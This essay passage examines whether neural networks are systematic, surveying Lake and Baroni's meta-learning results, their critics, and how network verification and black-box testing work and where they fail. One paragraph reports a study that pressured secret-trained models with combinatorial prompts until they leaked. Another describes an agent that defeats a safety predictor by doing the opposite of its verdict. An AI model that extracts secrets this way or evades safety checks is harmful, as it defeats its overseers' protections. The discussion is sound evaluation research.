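Anyone who has worked this out can interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The first three words give green, red, green, and "kiki" puts the blue from "lug" in front, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

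Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples to study and 10 new instructions to interpret, without telling them the rules. The participants' answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the right answer was longer than any they had studied. In about a quarter of their mistakes, they gave one coloured circle per word, as if every word named a colour.

The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no symbolic component. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language of four colour words and three function words. In each episode the network received the study examples and a new instruction as one string, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights according to its answer. Because "dax" might mean red in one episode and a function in the next, the network could do well only by working out the meanings from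 the study examples, not by memorising them. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on the language they had given to people, which they had kept out of training.

The network from their best training run got every test instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When they drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the 80.7% for people. That match is less striking because they had deliberately mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people made them. The results on the older benchmarks don't have this problem. A version of the method in which words kept exchanging meanings cut the error rate on new uses of "jump" from 99.27% to 0.22%, and on familiar words in new roles in COGS from 6.08% to 0.87%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*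 describes a separate experiment in which similar practice enabled a network to handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples.

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had "successfully" addressed the 1988 challenge. They also reported that the network got every item wrong on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than any in training, and on the new sentence structures in COGS. They write that practice helps when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if its instructions are new, but that practice alone won't enable a standard network to handle episodes unlike those it practiced on.

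### A hundred more strings in the same language

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested how far the success Lake and Baroni had reported extended within the same language. They used a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. It had trained only on correct answers, so its errors can't be imitations of human ones.

First they kept the study examples and changed only the instruction at the end. They generated 100 random instructions and ran each one under every possible assignment of words to colours and functions. The network solved 51 of them under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

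One of the failures is very close to a success. Let H be the held-out colour, whose word appears in the study examples only on its own, and let A be a colour whose word also appears with function words. Goodale and Mascarenhas write "surround", "after" and "thrice" for the functions that "blicket", "kiki" and "fep" had above. Lake and Baroni had tested the network on

H surround H after H thrice

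and it succeeded. The new string differs in one place:

A surround H after H thrice.

The correct answer to "A surround H after H thrice" is HHHAHA, because "A surround H" gives AHA, "H thrice" gives HHH, and "after" puts the second part before the first. The network gave this answer under 1,993 of 4,320 labellings, or 46%. Lake suggested shuffling the study examples in case their fixed order was causing the errors, and this raised the figure to 64%. Also accepting answers based on a different bracketing of the string, which the grammar was not meant to allow, raises the two figures to at most 70% and 86% respectively.

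Which colour was held out should make no difference at all, since nothing in the task depends on it. But it made a large difference to how often the network got this string right:

| Held-out colour | Fixed order of examples | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |

Goodale and Mascarenhas next replaced "thrice" with the rule "repeat n times" and tried different values of n. In training, every function word had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn the rule for values from two to eight, though it did increasingly worse towards eight, where there had been fewer training examples. It could not learn to repeat something once or nine times.

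The failure at one is harder to explain than the failure at nine, which might just reflect the familiar trouble with long outputs. Repeating a circle once means leaving it as it is, and the network had produced single circles for colour words throughout its training. When the rule fell outside the range from two to eight, the network couldn't even copy an answer from its study examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks on shorter and longer rules but none of length four, and these networks did not reliably handle four.

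Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, looked instead at how new the test languages were. Lake and Baroni had made sure that no grammar used for validation (checks during training) matched a training grammar, but two grammars can differ only in which word has which colour or function. Ignoring such differences, Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes had a set of function rules that had already occurred in training. A network could therefore do well by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out from the examples which word went with which rule. This ability is useful and goes beyond memorising sentences, but it is less than learning a language with new rules.

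Woydt and colleagues also found episodes in which the network's accuracy was only 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst one, it treated a word that meant "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The network they used appears to be the version trained partly on human mistakes, so some of its errors may be by design. They think the kind of error matters more than the number. If a network always reads "twice" as "thrice", one can predict its answer to the next instruction that contains the word. In another episode, though, the answers to instructions of the same form varied with the colours in them, so one cannot extrapolate from them.

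This is strong evidence that the network is not perfectly systematic, but it comes from one small network and one kind of training. A larger network, or one with more varied training, might not have the same gaps.

### How systematic are people?

One can reply that the critics set too high a standard. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that people are imperfectly systematic too. For example, both people and language models judge the validity of an argument less well when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks still lag behind people at combining familiar parts, and that small changes such as odd capitalisation can alter a language model's behaviour in unexpected ways, but they consider the gap "smaller than ever before". Because people deviate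 from strict rules, they expect networks trained on rule-governed tasks to describe human thinking more accurately than a purely symbolic model would. (Lake is one of the authors, so this is a defence of his method and not independent support for it.)

The comparison with people is incomplete, because neither Lake and Baroni nor Goodale and Mascarenhas tested people on the strings that the network got wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and in particular that anyone who had mastered the other repetition rules would have no difficulty with four.

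They also distinguish being able to do something from doing it on a given occasion. Someone who has had a bad experience with a man named Bill may react oddly to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" even though they can understand it. People who slip can often correct themselves if they look again. The network's errors on the 25 strings it got wrong under every labelling don't look like slips of this kind.

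Making the same mistakes as people may well be a virtue in a theory of the mind, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a machine to carry out every instruction correctly, since people would get a fifth of the instructions wrong.

### Larger models

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues applied the method to pictures instead of invented words. In *Compositional-ARC* (2025), each puzzle shows objects on a ten-by-ten grid, and an object's features determine what happens to it. In one episode, an object might rotate because of its shape, move right because of its colour, and grow to the left because it has a certain neighbour. Twelve study examples show these features singly and in pairs. The network then has to draw what happens to an object with all three. The three-part combinations of changes in the test episodes did not occur in the training episodes.

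A transformer with 5.7 million weights, trained on about 83,000 such episodes, drew exactly the right grid in 78.26% of cases. Three general-purpose language models did far worse: Gemini 2.0 Flash got 2.66%, GPT-4o 0.99%, and o3-mini, on its low reasoning setting, 0.53%.

The small network had practised on tens of thousands of puzzles of exactly this design, while the language models had only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that large language models can't combine three changes. Mondorf and colleagues also tried a language model with 8 billion weights that other researchers had trained on grid puzzles. It scored 0.70% at first and 78.20% after some further training on the study examples from the test episodes, which included none of the three-part answers. That model could learn to combine three changes, even though the prompt alone wasn't enough. The three general-purpose models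 date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what models can do at the end of 2026.

The same goes for the language tests in Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They call the model o3, but it was the smaller o3-mini on its high reasoning setting. In one test, they told it that "glart" could mean both a kind of alien creature and the action of pleasing. The model correctly accepted "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts", which has the same structure as "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", but it also accepted an ungrammatical version with an extra "glarts" on the end. In another test, it correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five that Murphy and colleagues counted as grammatical. One of the three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which is fine if Saul is, say,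 a robot that Jimmy might win as a prize.

Murphy and colleagues used 26 prompts, far too few to support their conclusion that deep learning has hit a wall that more computing power alone can't readily overcome. They acknowledge that they have no scores from people on the same prompts, and many people would surely hesitate over Jimmy and Saul. They also didn't hold any combinations out of training, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that the model could handle new ones.

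The strongest models of 2026 prove research-level theorems. A new proof combines known definitions, lemmas and techniques in a way nobody has before, so these models can do more than repeat combinations from their training data. Such proofs are much better evidence than what Griffiths and colleagues could offer a year earlier, such as a poem in the style of Shakespeare that proves there are infinitely many primes.

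Still, proving theorems doesn't show that a model is systematic. A model has proved a theorem if one attempt succeeds, however many failed before it. Being systematic means having no gaps, and a list of successes can't establish that, however impressive they are. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) describes current language models as able to solve superhuman tasks but "unreliable" at solving unseen problems by combining familiar ones. Some of the studies it cites for this are from 2022 and 2023, so the claim rests partly on models that are long out of date.

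Their own experiments suggest one way around the problem. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on short versions of various tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. By itself, the model improved less on the long versions than on the short ones. It did much better inside a program (a "harness") that stored the long text and let the model write code to split it up, with a separate call to the model for each piece. Each call involved only the sort of input the model could already handle. In the harness, performance on long tasks closely followed performance on short ones. But much of the combining happens in the code, so the result concerns the whole system and doesn't show that the network has become more systematic.

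A held-out test would be hard to run on a frontier model because it requires knowing which combinations were in the training data, and outsiders don't. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may have to confine claims of strong systematicity to networks they train themselves. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) propose instead having a model write a program that states the general rule, which avoids the need to find combinations the model has never seen. They report that advanced language models have deficiencies by this measure too.

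### What a high score shows

Every result so far concerns behavioural systematicity, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representational systematicity. A network that builds its representations from shared parts should behave systematically, apart from the effects of noise or limited capacity. Inferring shared parts from systematic behaviour is riskier, since a network may be able to produce the right outputs in other ways.

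Psychologists have long known that a subject can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Vegner and colleagues describe a test in which an animal sees two identical items and has to choose another identical pair over a pair of different items. Some species pass, and researchers took this as evidence that they grasp the relation "same". Later experiments showed that certain animals were responding only to how much variety there was in a set of items. Researchers found a similar problem in a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It was excellent at predicting the next turn, but its routes implied roads that don't exist. When the researchers forced it to make detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

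Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found a way a network can pass a held-out test without combining anything. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or picking out the most frequent one. Suppose the training set contains "sort, then take the most frequent letter" and the test contains "take the most frequent letter, then sort". The second sequence is new, but it always gives the same answer as the first, because sorting doesn't change which letter is most frequent, and a single letter is already sorted. A network that learned the first sequence as a single unit would get the second right too.

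To measure how much this matters, Pruthi and colleagues divided the sequences into groups that compute the same function and controlled how many groups the training and test sets shared. Networks trained only on final answers got 70% right when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training set, and 4% when none did. The 4% figure depends on a very strict definition of a new sequence, under which two sequences count as equivalent if they agree on just 1% of inputs. When they required agreement on 95% of inputs, accuracy was 84% on test sequences that supposedly had no equivalent in training, because many of them still partly overlapped with trained ones. Someone who used the looser definition would have mistaken this for a good score on new combinations.

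A test with no such overlap used operations that replace each letter with another according to a random table. Applying two tables in succession almost always has the same effect as a single table that the network hasn't seen. Networks trained on final answers got nothing right, even with only two operations in a sequence. Other networks, trained to write out the result of each step, got nearly everything right when the test sequences were as long as the training ones. They had seen the intermediate results in training, so they could apply one familiar table at a time. But these networks too did worse when an operation appeared in a position it had rarely occupied in training.

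Most of these networks were small, and the largest, Llama 3-8B, is now an old model. The effect in Llama was similar but less clear-cut. Extra training on some programs improved its predictions much more for other programs that did the same job than for programs that did a different one. We can't infer a frontier model's error rate from these results, but the problem with the test applies to networks of any size. If a network can handle a new combination using only what it has already learned as a whole, even a perfect score is no evidence that it can combine parts.

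To draw conclusions about untested combinations, we need a reason to think that the network handles them in the same way as the tested ones. Theorists have looked for such reasons in the training data. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes proofs that sufficiently varied training guarantees generalisation to new combinations under certain conditions, but also results showing that covering enough combinations isn't always sufficient. A reason could also come from the representations and steps inside the network that produce its answers. Without either kind of reason, a high score is mainly evidence about combinations like those in the test, and it can be hard to say in advance which ones those are. Lake and Baroni's network had a perfect score on their own test, but Goodale and Mascarenhas changed only the final instruction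 and found that the network got 49 out of 100 random strings in the same language wrong under at least some labellings.

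## What would systematicity give to someone proving a guarantee?

To prove that a system behaves as required, one has to cover every combination of parts, including those that no one has tested. Systematicity looks like the ideal help, because it ties what a system does with one combination to what it does with others. But discussions of networks and guarantees easily run three claims together:

- A: every network that the architecture allows is systematic.
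- B: this trained network is systematic.
- C: this trained network meets its specification.

Fodor and Pylyshyn deny A when they write that network architectures "permit arbitrarily punctate mental lives". Verification asks for C.

A implies B, because the trained network is one of those that the architecture allows. B does not imply A, so even if A is false, B may or may not hold for a particular network. If A were true, an engineer could infer B from the architecture before training. Without A, each set of weights needs its own argument.

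B doesn't imply C, because a system can be wrong in the same way everywhere. For example, a network might swap the subject and object of every sentence, so that it takes "John loves Mary" to mean that Mary loves John. It could still build its answers from shared parts by a single rule, but it would get everything wrong except sentences like "John loves John". Lake and Baroni's network made a milder error of this kind in the episode where it treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

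C doesn't imply B either. The table of four sentences in Goodale and Mascarenhas's thought experiment has no shared parts, but anyone can verify it by checking four rows. The table is still behaviourally systematic, but a network that meets a narrower specification may not be. If the specification covers only sentences with John as the subject, a network can meet it and fail on all other sentences. Systematicity hardly applies to the small network max(0, 2x + 1), whose output provably stays within its limit of 3, because its input has no parts.

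### Checking words instead of sentences

Suppose a system must work out who does what to whom in sentences made of a name, a verb and a name. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, there are 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million such sentences.

Suppose also that the system is an interpreter with one entry for each word and a single rule:

meaning of "x R y" = R(x, y), with the one who acts in first place.

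To prove the interpreter correct, we check that each of the 1,000 name entries picks out the right person, that each of the 100 verb entries picks out the right relation, and that the rule puts the two names in the right places. The interpretation of any sentence depends only on its three entries and the rule, so if these are correct, the interpretation is too. Checking 1,100 entries and one rule therefore proves the interpreter correct for all 100 million sentences.

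This proof assumes that the interpreter uses only the entries and the rule. If a programmer had added a line with a special answer for "Granny loves Arthur", the conclusion would be false and none of the 1,101 checks would reveal it. One can read a short program's source and see that there is no such line. A network's weights are just as open to inspection, but nobody can tell simply by reading them that there are no exceptions.

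The proof therefore uses representational systematicity. Behavioural systematicity would also reduce the checking if we could assume it, by an amount that depends on how strong it is. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, whoever can handle aRb can handle bRa. This would let us skip one sentence in each pair, leaving 50,050,000 to check, which is slightly more than half because sentences like "John loves John" have no partner. If the system also treated all names alike and all verbs alike, checking "John loves Mary" and "John loves John" would be enough. But behavioural systematicity is itself a claim about all 100 million sentences, so it needs its own proof, which has to start from something other than a sample of the system's answers.

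For a guarantee, systematicity also has to hold without exception. A network that follows the rule on all but one in a million sentences is more reliable than any person, and that might well be systematic enough for explaining minds. But it still gets 100 of the 100 million sentences wrong, and we can't identify those sentences by checking the words.

### Sentences of any length

A further rule could turn any sentence S into "x thinks that S", where x is any name. Each "thinks that" multiplies the number of sentences by 1,000, so there are 100 billion sentences with one and 100 trillion with two. There is no longest sentence, so no finite number of sentence-by-sentence checks could cover them all.

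Structural induction is a way to prove that a claim holds for every expression in a language. One shows that the claim holds for the simplest expressions, and that whenever it holds for the parts of an expression, it holds for the whole. Since every expression is built from the simplest ones in finitely many steps, the claim holds for all of them.

Here the simplest expressions are the 100 million sentences that the word checks have already covered. For the inductive step, suppose that the interpreter gets S right. It handles "x thinks that S" by interpreting S as it would if S stood alone, then forming THINK(x, meaning of S). This result is correct if the entry for "thinks that" and the new rule are correct. Checking these two items brings the total to 1,103 checks and extends the proof to infinitely many sentences.

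This step relies on Fodor and Pylyshyn's principle of compositionality, since S has to mean the same inside the longer sentence as it does by itself. The structure that they used to explain how a finite mind can understand so much also lets a finite proof cover it. (The proof is about an idealised interpreter. A real computer runs out of memory at some depth of nesting.)

A system can lack a property that all its parts have. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue that AI agents that are each provably safe alone can be unsafe together. For instance, one program might only write text to a file and another only run whatever the file contains. A proof by induction over the parts of such a system would fail at the step from parts to whole, even if the system divided neatly into parts.

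Nor is induction reserved for symbol systems. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, apply it to self-attention, which takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens so far. They argue that a network reading one token at a time can compute the same average. In simplified form, it stores the total weight W and the average A up to that point. When a token arrives with weight w and vector v, it updates them to

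W′ = W + w and A′ = (W·A + w·v) / W′.

After one token, the average is just that token's vector. If A is correct before an update, A′ is correct after it, so the result holds for texts of any length. (In the printed proof the network is supposed to store the weighted sum, which the update rule doesn't preserve. Storing the average repairs it.)

This holds whatever the weights are, because the network repeats the same arithmetic at every token. The repetition is in the arithmetic rather than in the structure of the sentence, so the proof shows that the network averages correctly, but not whether it determines who loves whom with its trained weights.

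### What testing can establish without structure

Someone who can only submit inputs and look at outputs can't use any of this. Agarwal and colleagues state that, in the worst case, a sound black-box verifier therefore needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of possible inputs. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) proves the sharper result that a deterministic tester who must never be wrong has to try every input before declaring a system safe.

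Suppose a tester tries all but one of the 100 million sentences, finds no mistakes and declares the system correct. Another system could give the same answers to every tested sentence and a wrong answer to the last one. The tester would have seen the same results from that system and declared it correct too.

Trying all 100 million sentences is feasible, since it takes about 28 hours at 1,000 sentences a second. Trying all the sentences with one "thinks that" would take three years, and trying all those with two would take more than 3,000 years.

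The alternative is to test a random sample and accept a statistical conclusion. If a system fails on a fraction ε of inputs, the probability that m random tests all miss the failures is (1 − ε)^m. To keep this probability below η, one needs roughly

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

tests, as *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* also derives (*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) goes on to consider systems whose failures depend on a hidden context). For ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05 this comes to about 3,000. So if 3,000 random sentences produce no mistake, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000 sentences. And the figure applies only if the sentences that matter in use come up as they did in the sample, which won't be so if someone is looking for the bad ones.

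Feng and Stiller measured how often a limited test misses leaks. They trained language models on made-up secrets, trained the models to varying degrees to refuse to reveal those secrets, and then tried all 4,096 prompts of a certain form on 48 pairings of a model and a secret. In 30 pairings, at least one prompt produced the secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of those 30 pairings, largely because 13 of the 30 leaked on seven prompts or fewer. When 256 random prompts reveal no leak, the 95% upper confidence bound is still 46 leaking prompts out of the 4,096.

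These prompts were combinations of parts, with eight options each for the role, the request, the form of the output and the pressure applied. The parts predicted to some extent which prompts would leak. When Feng and Stiller favoured prompts whose parts had already occurred in leaks, they found about 28% of the leaking prompts in 256 tries, compared with 6% for random choice. But this method missed all the leaks in about 43% of the pairings, no better than random choice, because it can't favour any parts until it has found a first leak. A regularity of this sort helps to find more failures, but a proof needs one strong enough to rule them out.

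Even a complete check applies only to the system as the tester ran it. One pairing leaked on one prompt when the prompts were run in batches of eight, but on none when they were run one at a time.

### Programs made of symbols can resist proof too

A system isn't easy to verify just because it is symbolic. Consider a program that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before stopping at 1. Its rules are simple and explicit, yet mathematicians worked for over eighty years without proving whether it stops for every starting number.

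A general obstacle lies behind such cases. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to what programs compute. If some programs have a property of input-output behaviour, such as always giving the right answer, and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) applies this to verifiers, stating that no general-purpose analysis is both sound and complete for a programming language that can express any computation.

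Franco and Gershenson give an argument of this kind about agents. Suppose an algorithm could predict whether any given agent is safe. An agent could then run this algorithm on its own description and do the opposite, taking a harmless action if the prediction is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if it is "safe", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

A neural network with fixed weights is in one respect simpler than a program. As Franco and Gershenson note, a single pass through a transformer with limited precision is a bounded computation. It always finishes, and one could in principle try every input up to a given length. Verification becomes undecidable when developers connect the model to a computer on which it can write and run arbitrary programs. Limiting the running time, the memory and the size of the dangerous programs makes the problem decidable again, though still intractable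 in general. So Rice's theorem applies to a classical architecture with unlimited memory but not to a network on its own. This doesn't settle how hard the bounded problem is for networks.

However, their title claims more than the theorems establish. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. Franco and Gershenson accept that safety might be provable for a single agent. They show that every correct certification method fails to certify some safe agents, including one that only repeats the same harmless request.

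An annual competition for programs that verify other programs shows how far people get in practice. Beyer and Strejček report the 2026 results in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*. The main part consisted of 36,402 tasks, each a program written in C with a property to prove or refute, such as that the program always terminates, never uses memory it shouldn't, or never reaches a certain function. A verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

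| Verifier | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 21,632 (59%) | 4 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 16,550 (45%) | 7 | 3 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 (44%) | 2 | 3 |

UAutomizer nevertheless won on points, because the scoring gives each category of tasks equal weight. In the largest category, where the task is to decide whether a program can reach a certain function, the best verifier solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks. Beyer and Strejček conclude that even the best tools are "far from solving all benchmarks".

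Every one of these C programs is a symbolic system with explicit rules, yet the best verifier left two fifths of the tasks unsolved. That share doesn't measure how much of the world's software is verifiable, because researchers collect the tasks partly to challenge the tools, and people who guide a proof by hand can prove much more than a program can in 15 minutes. The interpreter was easy to verify because its only loop is the descent into smaller and smaller sentences, which has to end, and because no part of it can change what another part does. Symbols make it possible to write a system like that, but most programs aren't written that way.

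### Building a symmetry into the network

If structure helps and symbols alone don't ensure it, one can also try to build the structure into a network. This works for some kinds of systematicity, and it partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn because it makes A true of a narrower family of networks.

The smallest example is a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = (a·x₁ + b·x₂, b·x₁ + a·x₂).

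An ordinary layer of this size has four independent weights, but this one has only two, each used twice. Swapping the inputs gives (a·x₂ + b·x₁, b·x₂ + a·x₁), which is the original output with its two numbers swapped. This holds for all values of a and b, even if one applies a ReLU to each output or stacks several such layers, so training can't change it.

Mathematicians call such a function equivariant, meaning that changing the input in a certain way changes the output in the corresponding way. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every change g in some set, here the exchange of two items. A permutation-equivariant network has this property for every reordering of its items.

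The layer also shows why this doesn't guarantee correctness. Suppose it should return its inputs in their original order. It does when a = 1 and b = 0, but when a = 0 and b = 1 it always swaps them, like the network that takes every sentence backwards. Given the guarantee from the architecture, though, one test is enough to prove whether the layer meets this specification. The input (1, 0) produces (a, b), which reveals both weights and so fixes what the layer does with every input. The ordinary layer would need a second test.

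Researchers have applied the idea to SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "jump twice". Exchanging "jump" and "run" in a command should exchange JUMP and RUN in the answer, so a network with this symmetry built in can transfer what it has learned about "run twice" to "jump twice". *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) describes earlier work in which equivariance solved the test with new uses of "jump", and extends the benchmark to larger sets of exchanges. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) notes that earlier designs could carry over one command only to a constant number of unseen ones, and presents a network that can potentially reach exponentially many. For example, if a command has two verbs and each can be any of four, applying the same rotation of the four verbs to the whole command gives 4 versions, while changing each verb independently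 gives 16.

*Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (2022) defines compositional generalisation as equivariance under replacing objects. The task is to predict what happens in scenes with several objects. If a model is exactly equivariant under every replacement, and each object has appeared somewhere in training, its performance carries over to all unseen combinations. The definition also gives a measure of failure, the equivariance error, which is zero for a perfectly equivariant model.

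Training can produce similar behaviour without the guarantee. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) observes that Lake and Baroni's method also teaches a network to treat verbs alike, but only through its training examples. In tests by Goodale and Mascarenhas, success on one instruction depended heavily on which colour was held out of the examples. That choice could make no difference in a network built to treat colours interchangeably.

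*Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) compares networks with built-in symmetry to an ordinary network trained on the same tasks. The networks process grids and should be equivariant, meaning that when a pattern in the input shifts or turns, the output shifts or turns with it. The networks with built-in symmetry passed every check to the limits of the computer's precision, except for one nonlinear version. The ordinary network did not become even approximately equivariant. The nonlinear version failed a check on quarter-turns when the test left out a margin of 4 or 5 cells at the edge of the grid, but passed with a margin of 6. So a guarantee by construction also has conditions, and they can be easy to get slightly wrong.

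Even if a network wasn't designed to have a symmetry, one can still try to prove that the finished network has it. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) treats the symmetry as a specification, namely that F(Tx) − T′F(x) = 0 for every x in some set, where F is the network, T is a change to the input and T′ is the corresponding change to the output. This turns a form of B into an instance of C. The proof may be as hard as any other about the network, but every later proof can use it.

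Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that produces systematic networks and excludes unsystematic ones, and using the same weight in several places is such a mechanism. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that networks can explain systematicity with enough mathematical ingenuity, but say that this has so far always involved "strong architectural constraints". Needing these constraints is a drawback for a theory of the mind, because someone has to explain where they come from, but an engineer can simply impose them.

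The engineer has to know the symmetry in advance, and it has to be exact. Any two names in a list of 1,000 may be interchangeable, but in ordinary English "Bill" also means an invoice and "Mark" is also a verb. A network that had to treat all names alike in every respect could not learn these other uses.

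## How are networks verified today, and how far does it reach?

Most network verifiers don't rely on systematicity. They take a network's weights as given and calculate which outputs are possible for inputs in a specified set, so nothing inside the network has to represent anything. In a 2026 competition, the best verifier proved nearly 2,000 properties this way, including some about a network with 138 million weights. These methods are still far from being able to verify a frontier language model, for reasons that only partly involve symbols.

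### Bounds

Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

One difference is always the negative of the other, so the ReLU sets at least one of them to zero, and f is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The largest value of f is 1. But a verifier has only the weights. Suppose it has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

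Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with an interval that is sure to contain it, and works through the layers in order:

- x₁ and x₂ are in [0, 1].
- x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 − 1 and at most 1 − 0, so it is in [−1, 1]. The same goes for x₂ − x₁.
- The ReLU turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1].
- The sum of two numbers in [0, 1] is in [0, 2].

The output never exceeds 2, but this doesn't settle whether it can exceed 1.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown". An output of 2 would require x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both to equal 1, which is impossible. The verifier can't rule this out because the intervals record only the range of each difference, not the relation between them.

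Linear bound propagation keeps track of such relations by using formulas as bounds. Write u for x₁ − x₂, so that x₂ − x₁ is −u. For u between −1 and 1, ReLU(u) never rises above the straight line (u + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends of the range. Likewise, ReLU(−u) is never above (−u + 1)/2. Adding the two gives

f ≤ (u + 1)/2 + (−u + 1)/2 = 1.

The two u's cancel, and the bound is exact in this case. Usually the bound is not exact, because a straight line can't match the ReLU's bend. At u = 0 the line is at 1/2 while the ReLU is at 0, and in a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer.

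### Splitting into cases

Considering two cases also improves the bound of 2. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₁ − x₂ is in [0, 1] and x₂ − x₁ is in [−1, 0]. The ReLU turns x₂ − x₁ into 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the ranges are swapped and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1, and the limit of 1.5 holds.

The verifier must apply the assumption x₁ ≥ x₂ to both units. If it applied the assumption only to x₁ − x₂, the interval for x₂ − x₁ would still reach 1 and the bound would remain 2. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, therefore uses each case's assumptions when it computes bounds.

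Branch and bound is the general procedure for verifying a network. The verifier computes bounds, and if they are good enough to prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it picks a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes new bounds for each. When every unit in a case has a fixed sign, the network is a linear function there, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. Apart from rounding errors, branch and bound is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

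But each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 uncertain units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Usually there are far fewer, because good bounds settle many cases early and some combinations of signs can't occur (in the example, the two differences can't both be positive).

A proof of this kind is about the network's weights and the arithmetic done with them. The verifier is a symbolic program and the specification is an explicit formula, but both are outside the network, so the network doesn't need symbols inside it to be verified.

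### How hard can it get?

A problem is in the class NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Looking for a counterexample is in NP, since one can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would provide fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows whether any NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

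Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding counterexamples in deep ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to networks with one hidden layer and one output.

One can see why by turning a logic problem into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of clauses true together, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Give the network one input for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "p or not q or r" is false only if p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0. The unit

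ReLU(q − p − r)

outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other choice of 0s and 1s. To exclude values in between, add

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each input x. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive anywhere between them. Now ask a verifier to prove that no input makes all of these expressions 0. Any counterexample is a solution to the logic problem, so a verifier that was always fast would solve 3-SAT fast.

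The 2026 competition included 100 networks built on this principle, from formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas had a solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers gave the right answer for all 100. NP-completeness is about the worst case, and many particular cases are manageable.

The difficulty in these networks comes from the formula. The formula is a representation with explicit constituents, and the problem would still be NP-complete without the network.

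The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on its number of inputs and layers. A layer of ReLU units divides the possible inputs into regions within which each unit stays either on or off. A layer of 100 units creates at most 5,051 regions if the network has two inputs, about 79 million if it has five, and about 10³⁰ if it has 100 or more. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers can grow.

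### The refuted hypothesis

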